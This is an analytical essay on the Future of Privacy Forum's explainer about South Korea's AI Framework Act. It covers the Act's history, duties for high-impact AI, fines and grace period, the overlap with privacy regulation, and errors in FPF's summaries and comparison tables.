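# The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis of South Korea's AI Framework Act

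## The explainer and the law it describes

*South Korea's New AI Framework Act* is a 2025 English-language guide to the first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence in the Asia-Pacific region. It was published by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit that studies data protection and technology law. The AI Framework Act (the Act) combines public support for the AI industry with duties for companies whose systems could do serious harm or produce convincing synthetic content. It also applies to foreign firms whose activity affects the Korean market or Korean users, so lawyers outside Korea had reason to want an account of it in English, because the official text is in Korean. FPF wrote for these readers, and the guide compares the Act with the European Union's AI Act to help practitioners understand where the two laws agree and differ.

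The explainer dates from between April and July 2025, because it mentions a change to Korean privacy law that took effect on 1 April, and a post that FPF published in July links to it. At that time, the Act was not yet in force, and the government had not released a draft of the detailed rules.

FPF's Asia-Pacific office is based in Singapore, whose data protection regulator hosted the office's first event in 2021. On its page, *The Asia-Pacific Team*, the office promises "strict neutrality" towards companies, countries and models of regulation, and says that FPF does not lobby or defend its members' interests. Those members include companies, and an Asia-Pacific Council of firms active in the region meets regularly and advises on the office's work. The three people FPF thanks for contributing to the explainer are Josh Lee Kok Thong, who runs the office; Dominic Paulger, its deputy director;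 and Vincenzo Tiani.

The explainer covers the questions a compliance department would ask: whether the law applies to a firm, what the firm must file, and how large the fine is. Nothing in it reads like advocacy for the companies, but one omission fits this focus on compliance. *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that Article 3(2), among the Act's opening principles, lets people affected by an AI system ask for an explanation of its results. FPF describes the operator's duty to have a plan for explaining results but doesn't mention that individuals can ask for an explanation.

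### How the Act came about

South Korea's government put an AI law on its agenda in December 2019, and lawmakers introduced a first bill in July 2021. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, was not a neutral observer, since he had advised the ministry in 2021 against copying the European model. Park (2026) recounts in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that a parliamentary subcommittee approved a merged bill in February 2023, but the bill lapsed when the legislative term ended in 2024.

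FPF attributes the difficulties to political uncertainty around the April 2024 general election. Park points to a dispute over whether the law should state a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. The ministry wanted the clause, but citizen groups objected and the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it. The clause disappeared during the next term. Park's account explains more, because it also shows why a law that its sponsors saw mainly as industrial policy ended up with binding duties. Park writes that ministry officials have hinted that they needed the regulatory parts to win over activists and progressive lawmakers.

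The new National Assembly soon had competing bills. FPF counts 20, but Park counts 19, as do the Korean law firm Yulchon in *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and the OECD in *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The difference isn't important, but 19 is the safer number. The committee responsible for science and communications unanimously approved a merged text on 26 November 2024. During the legislative process, "high-impact AI" replaced the European term "high-risk AI".

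On 17 December the bill cleared the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whose chairman urged members to pass it and fix any gaps later by amendment. The full Assembly passed it on 26 December, during the turmoil after the president's impeachment. The government promulgated it on 21 January 2025 as Law No. 20676, and it entered into force on 22 January 2026.

English accounts don't always distinguish these dates. FPF's opening sentence says South Korea adopted the law on 21 January 2025, which is the day it was promulgated. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also says the law passed in January, in the introduction to its translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). CSET's translator explains that the Korean word *gibonbeop* literally means "basic act", hence the name "AI Basic Act" in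 many sources, but that Korean translation guidelines prefer "framework act".

### Whom and what it covers

The Act has 43 articles, most of which concern government plans, institutions and help for industry. The duties that worry companies are in Articles 31 to 36.

Article 2 defines artificial intelligence as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning, reasoning and understanding language. It defines an AI system as an AI-based system that pursues a given objective with some degree of autonomy and adaptability, and infers predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect a real or virtual environment. This definition covers systems regardless of how dangerous they are, from spam filters to software that drives a bus. The Act distinguishes them by danger through the narrower categories of high-impact AI, generative AI and very large models.

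The Act's duties apply to the "AI business operator", which covers companies, other organisations, individuals and public bodies that do business connected with AI, either as developers or as deployers. A developer builds AI and provides it to others. A deployer offers a product or service that runs on someone else's AI, such as a travel agency's booking assistant built on another company's language model. FPF noticed that the obligations apply to both roles alike and wondered whether the government would later separate them. Park confirms this reading and considers the lack of separation one of the law's main structural faults.

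Under Article 4(2), the Act does not apply to AI that serves only national defence or security, and the government specifies by decree which AI qualifies. English versions of this exemption differ. FPF describes systems "developed and deployed exclusively" for these purposes, while a summary from NYCU, a university in Taiwan, has AI "developed or used solely" for them. The difference between "and" and "or" could matter for a commercial image-recognition model that an army buys and uses only for defence. The model could qualify under NYCU's wording but not under FPF's, because its maker developed it for the open market.

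That decree is a presidential decree, which in South Korea is binding secondary legislation that the executive issues within the limits set by statute, without a vote in the National Assembly. A statute may state a duty and leave the numbers, criteria or procedure to the decree, and much of the Act works this way. Article 2 allows a decree to add to its list of high-impact areas, and Article 34 requires operators to carry out their safety measures as the decree prescribes. Ministerial notices and guidelines rank below the decree. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which administers the Act, released drafts of the decree, notices and guidelines on 17 September 2025. The final Enforcement Decree followed on 21 January 2026, one day before the Act took effect.

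FPF was therefore describing a law that still lacked the details needed to put it into practice. The National Assembly also amended the statute itself at the end of December 2025. Among other changes, the amendment added a definition of training data, renamed the National AI Committee and widened its mandate. On FPF's reading, this presidential body can add to the duties for high-impact AI.

### What the explainer contains

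After a summary of key features, the text runs in six parts:

1. the Act's background and passage;
2. definitions, reach abroad, and the duties for high-impact AI, generative AI, very large models and foreign firms;
3. MSIT's powers to investigate and fine;
4. state support for training data and data centres;
5. a comparison with the EU AI Act;
6. a look ahead.

The second part describes the law itself in by far the most detail. Most of the sixth part concerns privacy law, including a bill to let companies reuse personal data for AI development and the plans of the Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection authority. FPF expected the commission to keep acting as a second AI regulator alongside MSIT, although the Act did not appear to mention the commission.

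The sixth part also contains FPF's list of matters that it expected the presidential decree to settle. There are three:

- the amount of computing power above which an AI system attracts extra safety duties;
- the revenue and user numbers above which a foreign operator must appoint a domestic representative, a person or firm in South Korea that deals with MSIT on its behalf;
- the detailed criteria for deciding which systems count as high-impact.

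The list was sensible, but it could have included more. Elsewhere in the text, FPF leaves two other matters to the decree, the technical form of labels on AI output and the scope of the defence exemption, in addition to the open question about developers and deployers. A company planning its compliance in mid-2025 would have benefited from adding these to the list.

Two companion documents extend the comparison. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act*, a May 2025 table that belongs to the explainer's fifth part, compares the Act with the EU AI Act in nine rows, from risk categories to penalties. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, a July 2025 post on Japan's new AI law, includes a three-way table with eleven rows, Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table*. Nine of these rows cover the same topics as the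 May table, with the Korean column almost unchanged, and the two new rows cover definitions and scope.

### How reliable the text is

FPF warns at the end of the explainer that it worked from a machine translation, which may contain inaccuracies, and that the explainer is not legal advice. The translation is more accurate than the warning suggests. Its definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "AI system" differ from CSET's only in phrasing. The third definition, of AI technology, uses the clumsy "utilization technology" where CSET has "application technologies", but this wouldn't mislead readers.

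The more serious slips arose in summarising. In its list of key features, FPF says that anyone who provides AI outside the high-impact category is "not regulated". The next item contradicts this by announcing mandatory labelling for generative AI. An image generator for party invitations is not high-impact AI, but its provider must still tell users that the output comes from AI. The body of the explainer then describes safety duties for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power and the requirement for foreign firms to have a domestic representative. Neither depends on a system being high-impact. Article 33 also requires operators to review in advance whether their AI is high-impact, so even the provider of a harmless system has a duty under the law.

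FPF puts the point better later in the explainer, where it calls most operators' obligations "minimal". The July post on Japan is also more carefully worded, with "most" AI systems outside the high-impact category escaping regulation. Someone who read only the explainer's summary would reach the wrong conclusion about any chatbot.

Compression also makes the explainer's list of high-impact sectors inaccurate. Its prose lists "biometric data analysis" and "education", but the statute covers only biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests and the assessment of pupils up to the end of secondary school. A fingerprint lock on an office door or a university's language tutor is therefore not on the list. The same sentence omits hiring and loan decisions, which surely concern more companies than nuclear plants do. The May table gives the whole list in its proper terms and is the better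 guide on this point.

On the Act's reach abroad, FPF advises companies to check whether they "indirectly impact" the Korean market, and treats this as a novel criterion that may make the Act broader than the European law. The word "indirectly" appears to be FPF's interpretation, since it is not in FPF's own paraphrase of Article 4(1), which refers to acts abroad that affect the domestic market or users, or in NYCU's paraphrase. A broad reading of "affect" may well be right, but the quotation marks make FPF's wording look like statutory language.

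Both tables also cite Article 5 for the rules on generative AI. In the contents list from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025), a state-funded body that translates Korean statutes, Article 5 concerns the Act's relationship to other laws. FPF probably meant item 5 of Article 2, which defines generative AI.

The worst errors are in the first row of the July table, on definitions. FPF gives the EU's definition of an AI system as software developed with techniques listed in Annex I, such as machine learning and statistical approaches. That definition comes from the European Commission's proposal of April 2021. The EU dropped this wording before adopting the law in 2024, and Annex I of the adopted version lists product-safety legislation instead. In the post introducing the table, FPF says the EU's definition was inspired by the OECD's, which is true of the adopted text but hard to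 reconcile with the definition in the table.

The Korean entry is wrong in a different way. Citing Article 2, it describes AI as a system that simulates human cognition and "is capable of autonomous information processing and decision-making". Nothing similar appears in CSET's translation, DLA Piper's summary or FPF's own explainer. Under the table's wording, a program that only scores job applicants for a human recruiter might not count as AI, because it makes no decisions. It is clearly AI under the Act, which includes systems that make predictions or recommendations and recognizes different degrees of autonomy.

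Together the two mistakes hide how similar the EU and Korean definitions are. The adopted EU definition covers machine-based systems that have varying levels of autonomy, may be adaptive, and infer how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 2 of the Korean Act gives nearly the same definition. A company that has already worked out which of its products are AI systems in Europe has done most of that work for South Korea, but FPF's table would lead it to think it had to start again.

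## Is the law balanced? FPF's verdict and its rivals

The explainer's title calls the Act "a balancing act between innovation and regulation". In its July 2025 post on Japan's AI law, FPF says South Korea "charts a middle course" between the European Union, which regulates AI much as it regulates dangerous products, and Japan, which wants to attract investment and avoids penalties. Others who have studied the Act think it leans too far to one side, though they disagree about which.

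### The case for a middle course

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans faces different obligations in Japan, the EU and South Korea. Under Japan's AI law, the bank need only "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. The law contains no fines, although Japanese news outlets expect the government to name serious offenders publicly. The EU's law sets detailed requirements that the system must meet before anyone uses it, with severe penalties for breaches. The Korean Act lists loan assessment as a high-impact area, so the bank needs human oversight, a risk management plan and a plan for explaining results. It faces a fine of at most KRW 30 million, about USD 21,000. The bank's spam filter brings almost no obligations in South Korea.

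The Act also does not ban any use of AI outright, whereas the EU bans several. It encourages impact assessments instead of requiring them. Government agencies buying high-impact AI must give priority to products that have undergone one. FPF considers this use of public purchasing relatively new.

The promotional half of the law gives companies support in return. MSIT must support the production and distribution of training data, fund projects that create it, and set up an integrated system for providing it to the private sector. Article 25 lets the government give financial and administrative help to AI data centres, which FPF expects to serve small firms as well as large ones. Kyoungjin Choi, a law professor who heads the Korean Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, reaches a similar verdict in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, which describes the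 law as a distinct approach that combines minimal regulation with promotion.

### The critics and the ministry

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, likes the promotional half too. Its *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy*, from September 2025, approves of a single national strategy and notes that the government's AI budget was to rise from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion in 2026. ITIF objects that the Act puts strategy, promotion and regulation into one statute, so that bad rules can undermine good industrial policy.

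ITIF finds the rules blunt. It opposes mandatory labels and the computing threshold for large models, and it argues that the duties for high-impact AI should focus on how well a system performs instead of whether the company has done its paperwork. It wants each ministry to set measurable standards for its own sector and a state standards institute to design the tests. It also wants to stop the presidential AI committee from dictating regulatory changes, arguing that the health ministry, for example, knows more about medical AI than a general committee does. Regulating performance is a reasonable goal, but it would first require agreement on how to measure whether a hiring system is fair, and the paperwork rules give companies requirements they can follow in the meantime.

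ITIF also complains that the definition of an AI system could include statistical models in spreadsheets. This hardly matters for a spreadsheet that forecasts ice-cream sales, because it falls outside the narrower categories that carry most duties. A simple statistical credit score better supports ITIF's complaint, since loan assessment is on the high-impact list and the Act makes no exception for old techniques.

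Korean civil society groups think the Act protects people too little. Byoung-il Oh, president of the digital rights group Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, wrote for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC) that these groups want an AI law quickly but object to this one. They say it bans nothing, has weak penalties, exempts defence and security, and defines "affected persons" without giving them rights or remedies. Oh worries about hiring software, police cameras that identify and track people, and digital textbooks that monitor pupils' study after school.

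The Act does cover some of this. In CSET's translation, the high-impact list includes hiring software and police face recognition, so their makers have duties even though the systems are legal. A textbook is on the list only if it assesses pupils. Oh also overlooks the right to ask for an explanation, but the Act sets no fine for ignoring such a request, so the complaint still holds in practice.

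Oh also overstates the EU's restrictions on facial recognition. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* reproduces remarks in which Oh says the EU bans facial recognition in public spaces. The ban covers only real-time identification for law enforcement, and it has exceptions. Even so, South Korea's Act has no equivalent.

Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, criticizes the September 2025 draft of the Enforcement Decree in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece for the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Min calls the resulting system "largely an empty shell". The ministry postponed the fines and declined to add any new area to the high-impact list. It set the thresholds for large models and foreign firms so high that few would reach them. It also excused companies that use another firm's AI from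 separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Min concludes that meaningful oversight will have to come from privacy law.

Min was writing about a draft, but the criticism also applies to the final decree. In December, Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that MSIT would finalise the text without major changes.

MSIT acknowledges that it wants light rules. According to the US International Trade Administration, its minister reaffirmed a policy of minimum regulation in April 2025. In a January 2026 press release quoted by Park, the ministry said that the Act follows the principle of "minimum necessary regulation" and keeps companies' obligations and sanctions small. But Yoo reported that the ministry rejected industry calls to suspend the Act's duties and offered flexible enforcement instead.

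Park noticed that MSIT spoke of "balancing facilitation and regulation" before the Assembly passed the law, but preferred "pro-innovation" afterwards. FPF's verdict, which resembles the earlier description, is a fair account of the statute, but the later description is a better guide to how the ministry has used its discretion.

### Investigations, orders and fines

Article 40 lets MSIT investigate suspected breaches of the rules on notices and labels, large-model safety and high-impact AI. Ministry officials can demand data, visit a company's premises and examine business records. If they confirm a breach, the ministry can order the company to stop or correct it.

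Some companies feared being investigated more than being fined. In 2025, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported concern that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. It also reported that the government planned to add exceptions. The exceptions in the draft decree were narrow. According to ITIF, they let MSIT skip an investigation if it already has enough evidence, or if a complaint is frivolous or meant to obstruct officials.

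ITIF wants the ministry to protect business secrets and to request only the information it needs to check compliance. Article 42 already helps protect those secrets. Anyone who leaks confidential company information obtained through work under the Act faces up to three years in prison or a fine of up to KRW 30 million. Oddly, ITIF also asks for milder treatment of minor offences under Article 42, as if the article punished companies, although ITIF's own summary shows that the article protects them.

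Article 43 sets the administrative fines, but published accounts disagree about the penalty for failing to label generative AI. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, says this failure could lead to a fine of up to KRW 30 million. *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Shin & Kim, distinguishes two duties in Article 31. It says a company risks a fine directly if it fails to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative or high-impact AI, whereas MSIT issues a corrective order if the company fails to label the output. Choi and ITIF support this reading, because both list the same three grounds for a fine: missing advance notice, failure to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying an order. A missing label therefore leads to a fine only if the company ignores an order to add it.

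| Breach | First sanction | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| No advance notice that a service uses generative or high-impact AI | Fine | Immediately |
| No domestic representative, where the Act requires one | Fine | Immediately |
| No label on AI output | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |
| Missing safeguards for high-impact AI | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |
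| Missing safety measures for very large models | Corrective order | After the company disobeys |

Oddly, this means a shop that forgets to announce its chatbot risks an immediate fine, while a hospital whose diagnostic AI has no human oversight gets an order first. The hospital may lose more in the end, because an order to stop using a product could cost it far more than KRW 30 million. But the Act's fine for ignoring that order is still at most KRW 30 million.

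FPF says the Korean law takes a "moderate enforcement approach". The EU AI Act's maximum fine is EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. At the exchange rates in FPF's July post, EUR 35 million is about 1,700 times the Korean maximum. That comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the EU reserves its highest fines for banned practices, and South Korea bans none. Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps fines for breaching its high-risk and transparency duties at EUR 15 million or 3% of turnover.

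For a company with annual revenue of KRW 1 trillion, a 3% fine would be KRW 30 billion, a thousand times the Korean maximum. The maximum Korean fine would be 0.003% of its revenue. That is negligible for a company of this size, so it is hard to call the fine moderate.

The result is different for start-ups, because the EU's limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two amounts. If a start-up earns KRW 1 billion a year, 3% is KRW 30 million, the same as the Korean maximum. If it earns less, the Korean limit for the same kind of breach is higher.

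A flat maximum fine can worry small firms and still fail to deter large ones, and critics have made both complaints about the Act. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, cites a December 2025 survey in which 98% of 101 Korean AI start-ups did not feel ready to comply. Lee also argues that the fine means little to most medium-sized and large companies and should rise. ITIF would scale sanctions to the severity of the breach. Linking the maximum to revenue, as the EU does, would address more of the problem, because MSIT could threaten large companies with bigger fines without frightening small ones.

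### The grace period

For now, MSIT is refraining from using most of these powers. In November 2025 it promised at least a year of guidance before any fines, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The grace period began when the Act took effect and also covers investigations and corrective orders, according to Shin & Kim, so a company that breaks the rules during this period will not usually be investigated. The duties are still binding, and a help desk advises companies on how to meet them.

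MSIT has kept an exception for very serious cases. Shin & Kim mention loss of life and human rights violations, and Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* adds damage to the nation.

One possible case arose in the month the Act took effect, when xAI's model Grok was turning ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit images. Lee writes that the Act would only require a watermark on such images and fine xAI if it was missing. On Shin & Kim's reading, xAI could be fined only after disobeying an order, and during the grace period MSIT would first have to decide that the case was serious enough to investigate. South Korea's law on sexual violence carries a stronger sanction, which Lee notes is up to five years in prison for making sexually explicit deepfakes with the intention of distributing them. Any assessment of how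 well Koreans are protected from AI has to include such laws.

MSIT promised a grace period of at least one year, so it cannot end the period before 22 January 2027 without breaking its word, but it could extend it beyond that date. In July 2026, Lee still considered an extension an open question and recommended phasing in enforcement instead, with higher penalties. Businesses have reason to like the present arrangement. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026) reported in October that Amazon's cloud division considered the Korean law a reference for regulation elsewhere, and highlighted the first year's emphasis on guidance over punishment. Amazon sells AI services, so its approval is better evidence that the regime is comfortable for companies than that it works.

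### What has changed since FPF wrote

The EU has since delayed part of its own law. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a column on compliance, the Korean lawyer 이 (2026) explains that the EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit-scoring tools, will now apply from December 2027. The EU's transparency duties, including the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot, have applied since 2 August 2026 as planned.

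This changes FPF's ordering of the three jurisdictions, at least for a while. A company selling hiring software in Seoul and Paris has been subject to Korea's high-impact duties since January 2026, nearly two years before the corresponding European duties begin. Korea is unlikely to fine the company during the grace period, but its law is currently more demanding than the EU's for this product. For an ordinary chatbot, both laws already require disclosure, and the EU can impose much larger fines.

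South Korea has meanwhile strengthened the promotional side of its Act through a December 2025 amendment, which took effect in two stages. Changes to the presidential committee and support for AI specialists applied from 22 January 2026, as Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) explains. The provisions that needed a further decree, mainly on the use of AI in the public sector, followed on 21 July. They include a scheme for confirming which AI products and services should receive priority in public purchasing. The paper warns companies not to confuse this scheme with the older procedure for asking MSIT whether a system is high-impact.

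The amendment also requires the government, when making policy, to hear from people who have difficulty using AI. Under MSIT's draft decree of May 2026, these include jobseekers, farmers, women returning to work after a career break, and employees of small firms outside the capital region. This social measure concerns access to AI, whereas Oh's complaint was about protection from it. Neither Shin & Kim nor 이 reports any new prohibition or higher fine in the amendment.

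More changes may follow. In the action plan it finalised in February 2026, the presidential committee told MSIT to take steps to amend the Act, according to Park. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reports that the ministry has also begun an early review with industry, academics and civil society.

### Two regulators

FPF's main reservation about the Act was that companies may have to satisfy two AI regulators. MSIT is the regulator by law, but the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) may also act as one in practice because it already supervises AI that uses personal data.

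The explainer's example is DeepSeek, a Chinese generative AI app. In February 2025, eleven months before the Act took effect, the PIPC announced a temporary suspension of new downloads because of possible breaches of the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). The commission was also planning on-site inspections of AI agents and a review of how AI services for legal work and recruitment used personal information. The DeepSeek case supports Min's view that the real enforcement power lies in privacy law, since the PIPC acted against a well-known AI product without needing an AI law.

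The overlap remained in 2026. DLA Piper states that existing personal information rules continue to apply to AI alongside the Act. Shin & Kim give the example of a service that uses AI to transform content its users upload. The company must label the result under the AI Framework Act. If the upload contains personal information, the company also needs a legal basis under PIPA for using that information. The law firm advises planning how to fit the label and the privacy notice on one screen. 이 points out that a company that uses AI only to summarise internal documents still has to consider privacy, even though that use alone does not make it an AI business operator.

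Much of this overlap is ordinary. MSIT checks whether users know they are dealing with AI, and the PIPC checks whether the company had the right to use their data. A company can satisfy both without contradiction, though it has to do the work twice. Cases are harder when both authorities examine the same decision, such as when software trained on personal data rejects a job applicant. Choi expected the presidential committee to coordinate the ministries and agencies in such areas. ITIF's proposal to remove the committee's power over regulation would make that coordination harder.

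When FPF wrote its analysis, the National Assembly was considering a bill that would have involved the PIPC more deeply. The bill proposed a new Article 28-12 of PIPA, which would let companies develop or improve AI using personal information they had collected for another purpose. FPF thought it arguably the most significant of the government's and lawmakers' other efforts to promote AI. The article would cover only data that is hard to use for AI development once anonymised or pseudonymised, and companies would need technical, administrative and physical safeguards. The project would also need an acceptable aim, such as the public interest or AI innovation, and could pose only a minimal risk of harm to the people concerned or to others.

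The PIPC would have to confirm that a project met all these conditions, and it could add more. A Korean company that wanted to train a model on old customer records would therefore need the privacy regulator's approval first, whereas the AI Framework Act requires no approval from MSIT to train a model.

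## Duties for high-impact AI

A company does not need MSIT's permission to sell high-impact AI either. It decides for itself whether its system belongs in this category, and if so, it must introduce safeguards and keep evidence of them. Article 2(4) sets two conditions, and a system is high-impact only if it meets both. It must operate in an area on the Act's list, and it must be capable of significantly affecting or endangering human life, physical safety or basic rights. The list in CSET's translation names ten areas:

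1. energy supply;
2. the production of drinking water;
3. systems for providing and using health care;
4. medical devices, including digital ones;
5. the safe management of nuclear materials and facilities;
6. biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
7. judgments or evaluations with a significant impact on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan assessments;
8. the main operation and management of vehicles, transport facilities and transport systems;
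9. decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service;
10. the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to the end of secondary school.

An eleventh item allows additions by decree, but MSIT declined to make any. FPF's comparison table shows that the EU's list also names migration, border control and the administration of justice. The Korean item on public bodies may cover some decisions in these areas.

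A hospital's automatic appointment reminders involve health care but can hardly endanger anyone, so they are not high-impact. Item 7 is harder to interpret, because hiring and loans are only examples of what it covers. Kang Ji-won, a Korean lawyer, told a seminar in November 2026 that companies cannot tell whether it extends to insurance pricing, automated investing or personnel decisions other than hiring, as ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026) reports. Kang asked only that the law specify which of these count.

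### What operators must do

Article 33 requires operators to review "in advance" whether their AI is high-impact, which FPF takes to mean before the product goes on the market or into live use. An operator that is unsure may ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm whether its AI is high-impact. According to the ministry's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, a company that has already concluded that its AI is high-impact can start carrying out the duties without requesting confirmation.

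FPF then sets out the requirements of Article 34. For the maker of software that marks school exams, they would mean roughly the following:

- a risk management plan, covering how the software might mark unfairly and what the company will do about it;
- a plan for explaining results as far as is technically feasible, including the main criteria behind a mark and an overview of the training data;
- "user protection measures", such as testing, secure handling of data and a way to complain;
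- human oversight by people who can step in when the marking goes wrong;
- records of what the company did to make the software safe and reliable.

The decree adds two requirements that FPF could not have known about. Operators must keep the records for five years. They must also post on their premises or website the main points of their plans and protection measures, along with the name and contact details of the person overseeing the system, but they may leave out trade secrets.

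MSIT's guideline lets existing staff take on risk management, although the ministry recommends that they be independent of the development team. It does not require round-the-clock human oversight, and it calls for a detailed explanation only when a result seriously affects users' rights. Operators must have a risk management plan, but the guideline has no legal force. Article 34 also lets MSIT publish detailed measures in a notice, but the ministry may only recommend that operators follow them.

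Park objects that the same checklist applies to very different systems. A rejected job applicant needs to know the criteria behind the decision, whereas test procedures and incident logs are more useful for a train control system. Human oversight also differs, since a person can approve each hiring decision, but a self-driving vehicle needs someone who can intervene in an emergency.

### Impact assessments and public purchasing

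Under Article 35, operators "shall endeavor" to assess how a high-impact product could affect people's basic rights before they offer it. FPF concluded from this wording that assessments are not mandatory, and Park confirms that companies face neither an order nor a fine for skipping one.

According to Andrew Eichen's 2026 IAPP analysis of the decree and guidelines, a company carrying out an assessment identifies the people its product could affect and the constitutional rights at stake. It then judges how serious the harm could be and records how it will limit that harm. It can reuse a comparable assessment made for the EU AI Act.

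Assessed products receive priority in public purchasing, which gives companies an incentive to do this work. FPF considered it novel that the legislature wrote this incentive into the statute, and saw it as typical of a law that tries to promote innovation and manage risk together. But the incentive only matters to companies that want to sell to the state, so a firm that sells hiring software to private employers, for example, gains nothing from it.

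Shin & Kim explains that since July 2026, agencies have also had to give priority to AI products in general under Article 16(3). An unassessed AI product can now have an advantage over one without AI, although assessed products should still come first when an agency chooses between high-impact systems. Park notes that a separate law will require public bodies that use AI to carry out impact assessments from 28 February 2027.

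### Which systems qualify in practice

The decree does not set the detailed criteria that FPF expected. It lists factors to weigh: the area of use, the severity and frequency of risks to basic rights, and the characteristics of the particular application. Lee complains that the definition is still unclear. Most of the detail is in another MSIT guideline, which covers each sector separately.

In many sectors, whether a system counts as high-impact depends heavily on human review. Eichen reports that a system is generally not high-impact if a person with proper authority examines the substance of its output and makes the final decision. The system is more likely to be high-impact if the person approves the output without examining it properly. Human review is irrelevant in some sectors, such as medical devices, where high-impact status depends on the official device classification. For decisions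 about individuals, operators also consider whether life or safety is at stake, whether the decision significantly changes someone's rights, and whether the person could recover from the harm.

According to Park's summary, the guideline covers fully automated hiring, fully automated supply of electricity or drinking water, and medical devices in the highest risk class. It also covers school exams, certain loan reviews that AI significantly affects, and self-driving cars of Level 4 and above, which need no human driver under set conditions.

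Article 34 requires human oversight as one of several safeguards for high-impact AI, but good human review may keep a system from counting as high-impact in the first place. The company would then have none of the article's duties, including those to explain results and keep records. Suppose a recruiter at first checks every recommendation from a hiring system, then gets busy and starts approving them all. The system may have become high-impact, but Article 34 would not have required the company to keep the records that could reveal the change.

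According to Park, MSIT narrowed the category in response to concerns that the Act would duplicate existing rules for particular sectors. In January 2026 the ministry said that few uses of AI other than Level 4 self-driving cars currently qualified, and that the rules were meant for future risks. This is hard to reconcile with the loan reviews and school exams in its own guideline, unless Korean banks and schools hardly use AI for them. The Act may not add much for self-driving cars either, because the decree exempts them, along with digital medical products, nuclear facilities and self-navigating ships, from some or all of the Article 34 duties if they comply with their own sectors' laws.

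A company that asks MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact should receive an answer within 30 days, according to an Asia Business Daily report on the draft decree. The ministry can extend this period once by another 30 days. Eichen points out that the answer is administrative guidance and does not bind the courts. A court could still find that a system is high-impact after MSIT has said it is not.

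### Developers and deployers

The decree only partly separates the duties of developers and deployers, an issue FPF had left open. Under Article 27 of the decree, a deployer can rely on its supplier's risk management, explanation plan and user protection measures if it has not significantly changed the system's function. The deployer remains responsible for human oversight and record-keeping. The deployer may ask the developer for the documents it needs, and the developer must try to cooperate.

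Eichen doubts that this is a complete exemption and expects deployers to build the developer's measures into their own procedures. MSIT's duty guideline supports this reading, since a company that buys a system and only operates it still needs a risk management plan, though it may adopt the developer's.

The guidelines also divide the work within each duty. Eichen's account of the division, in shortened form, is as follows:

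| Duty | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Deals with risks from design, data, training and testing | Deals with risks in actual use, including misuse |
| Explanation | Documents how the system works and what data trained it | Decides how users get explanations and publishes the procedure |
| User protection | Designs and tests the system for safety | Tests it in its real setting and handles complaints and objections |
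| Human oversight | Builds in ways to intervene and stop the system | Makes sure staff can use them |
| Records | Keeps its own documents | Keeps its own documents |

A deployer that significantly changes a system becomes a developer and takes on both sets of duties. MSIT's example is a company that builds a general-purpose AI model into a high-impact system. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a technology industry group, had asked for a similar rule in its comments on the draft decree. It wanted a deployer to be responsible if it adapts a general-purpose system for a high-impact use the system's developer never intended.

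Park still finds gaps in the guidelines, which do not clearly exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact rules. The guidelines also call for developers to give deployers information and training, which is difficult when a developer publishes a model online for anyone to download.

### Users and affected persons

Park's main criticism concerns whom the duties protect. The Act distinguishes a user, who receives an AI product or service, from an affected person, whose life, safety or basic rights the product or service significantly affects. Park illustrates the difference with hiring software that one company develops, a start-up resells, and an employer uses to screen job applicants. Under the EU AI Act, both the developer and the employer have duties that protect the applicants.

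Under MSIT's guideline on high-impact status, however, the employer is a user of the software, according to Park. It is not an operator because it does not offer anyone an AI product or service. The developer and the reseller must therefore protect the employer, but not the applicants.

Park explains this as a side effect of MSIT's attempt to limit the burden on the wider economy. The ministry did not want to regulate every business that uses AI, so it moved their duties to developers and resellers. Because these companies often have no direct contact with the public, the ministry focused protection on their customers. Developers now have to monitor systems that other companies run. A small reseller has to make provision to compensate an employer that may be much larger and better able to protect itself by contract. Park suspects that MSIT's background in telecommunications influenced this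 approach, since telecoms regulators are used to protecting subscribers from powerful network operators.

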